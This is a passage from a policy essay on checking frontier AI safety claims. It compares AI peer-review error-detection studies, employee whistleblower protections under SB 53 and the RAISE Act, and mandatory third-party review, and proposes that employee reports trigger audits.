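AI tools may let reviewers examine far more than a small sample. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 errors for about 30 cents per paper, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in papers on astrophysics and machine learning. The strongest systems detected 57 to 73 percent of the subtle errors, while the weakest missed most errors, even blatant ones.

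These results are impressive compared with those of human reviewers in the older trials, although the papers and errors were different. But the best system in Litvak's test made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many were right. A company's safety team or an outside reviewer would have to separate the real errors from the false alarms. Using many models doesn't solve everything, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which a panel of nine AI judges was worth only about two independent votes.

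The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. A reviewer who reads only the finished document is unlikely to know what was left out, but the employee who saw the third run of the pathogen trial does know. Insiders are therefore most valuable for finding the flaws that document review is most likely to miss.

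Better access partly makes up for this. In another study that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, automated checkers with access to an experiment's execution logs caught nearly all the failures planted in how it was run. They were worse at noticing when a paper and its code disagreed. Reviewers who receive logs and transcripts can look for repeated runs that a write-up leaves out, if the company hands over complete records.

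Outside reviewers have the clearest advantage in recognizing flaws. Finding flaws is their job, and they don't have to decide whether a flaw meets a statutory definition before they mention it. A reviewer who can read the company's whole case for a model may notice that ten studies share one assumption. But the reviewer's contract may exclude the relevant topic, much as a whistleblower statute can exclude an employee's concern.

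Reviewers do not risk losing a job at the company they criticize, but they can lose access or a future contract. Their reports also reach the public with redactions. They can usually judge the evidence themselves, so the fourth premise is less of a problem for them than for an attorney general, though outside readers still have to trust their judgment. Their timing can be better or worse than an insider's. A review that begins before a decision can prevent a mistake, but METR's assessment of Anthropic's mid-July models ended after the release, when a review can only correct one.

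### Is disclosure enough for now?

One position is that governments should rely on disclosure and transparency until the science of evaluation matures. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the dilemma behind this position, which is that rules made too early may lock in bad methods, while waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence that lawmakers can use later. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that information about models used inside a company can help governments and auditors find risks. It also suggests that publicity could make companies compete to have the best practices.

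This position is also more politically feasible. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a Washington research institute's comparison of frontier AI rules, found that the most demanding state proposals failed while laws close to existing industry practice passed. New York's legislature removed mandatory outside evaluation from its frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, after fierce opposition. If requiring audits would lead a governor to veto the bill, a transparency law does more good.

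Still, a company can disclose only what it knows. If an agent has misread its own experiment and no employee has noticed, even an honest company will publish the error. Transparency laws also do not always protect insiders. CSIS notes that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, so employees in New York have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

ARI, by contrast, wants third-party verification to be mandatory. It argues that without such verification, SB 53 may be enforced only in fairly egregious cases. Brundage and colleagues add that many of the details that matter are legitimately secret and need an expert to interpret them, so publishing more documents cannot by itself show that a company deserves trust. This is the strongest argument for compulsory review, because it applies even when everyone at the company is honest.

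A duty to hire an auditor would not be enough, though, because a compliance audit can miss an honest error such as the truncated answers. ARI itself notes that SB 53 sets no minimum standard for frameworks, so a company could write in its framework that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk, and an auditor could truthfully report full compliance. Mandatory review also needs more qualified reviewers than there are now, and Brundage and colleagues warn that it could turn into a "checkbox exercise".

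The evidence best supports the view that protected disclosure and third-party review are both needed, and that neither can replace the other. Disclosure exposes almost no errors that employees haven't seen and almost no weaknesses in the overall case. Reviewers may miss results that insiders know about, because a company can usually hide a result more easily from an outside reviewer than from the employee who produced it. A government that can fund only a little review should at least let insiders help decide where the reviewers look.

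### Reports that trigger a review

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors combine regular, thorough assessments with extra reviews after events such as a major release or a serious incident. A legislature could let credible employee reports trigger these extra reviews too. The employee would name the safety claim and the suspected fault. A state official would check only whether the report was specific enough to investigate, then pass it to an independent reviewer with the power to obtain the original records. As in university misconduct cases, the reviewer should secure those records before the company learns of the allegation, or at the same time.

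Companies would object that a single employee could hold up a release worth billions of dollars. The delay should therefore be short, perhaps ten working days, and apply only to decisions that depend on the disputed claim. The reviewer could end it early if the report was plainly wrong. A penalty for knowingly false reports, like the Directive's, would deter abuse. Some good reports would take longer to resolve, so lawmakers would have to decide whether the reviewer could extend the delay.

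Random reviews would also help hide the reporter. In the example, reviewers examine 20 claims at random and about 10 because of a report. When a reviewer asks for the records of the pathogen trial, the company knows only that there is roughly a one-in-three chance that somebody reported it. If reviewers came only after reports, the company would have reason to search for the source after every visit.

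The findings should then go to everyone who can act on them. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for sending outside risk assessments to other affected parties as well as the developer, and suggest that it could also carry incident reports. The system could also carry employee reports, with names removed. An official who received similar complaints from employees at two companies might then recognize a fault in a test both companies used.

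### Protection for speaking to reviewers

If lawmakers added accredited evaluators to the permitted recipients of protected disclosures, employees could also bring their concerns directly to reviewers. This might have prevented some of the dispute between OpenAI and the three researchers it dismissed. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation program and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modeled on the American body that oversees accounting firms. With such a program, employees could easily find out which evaluators qualified.

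Legal protection might not be enough to make people talk. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* warns that staff may censor themselves in front of reviewers, partly because they worry about breaching confidentiality agreements. It recommends anonymous surveys, private interviews, and a clear explanation from management of what employees may share. The reviewer would also have to keep an employee's identity from the company paying for the review. OpenAI currently requires assessors to involve the company when an employee approaches them without approval, which would undermine that anonymity.

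*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes a way to protect sources, designed for treaties between countries. Every relevant employee would visit the inspectors for the same length of time, so nobody could tell who had revealed something. The two sides would agree in advance on what employees may say. Employees could describe a possible violation and where to look for proof, but generally could not hand over copies of models, data or code. According to the paper, this is impractical for a company with 100,000 employees. For a safety team of 40, however, half-hour interviews would take only 20 hours.

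Interviews would not uncover errors in AI-written research that none of the 40 had read. A company could reduce that problem by promising in its frontier AI framework that a named employee will check a random sample of the transcripts and raw data behind every AI-written safety claim, and that outside reviewers will sometimes repeat the check. The employee would have a strong argument that SB 53 covers them, because assessing the risk would be part of the job. If the company skipped the check to meet a release date, it would violate its own framework, and employees can report that violation even if nobody yet knows whether the research was wrong.
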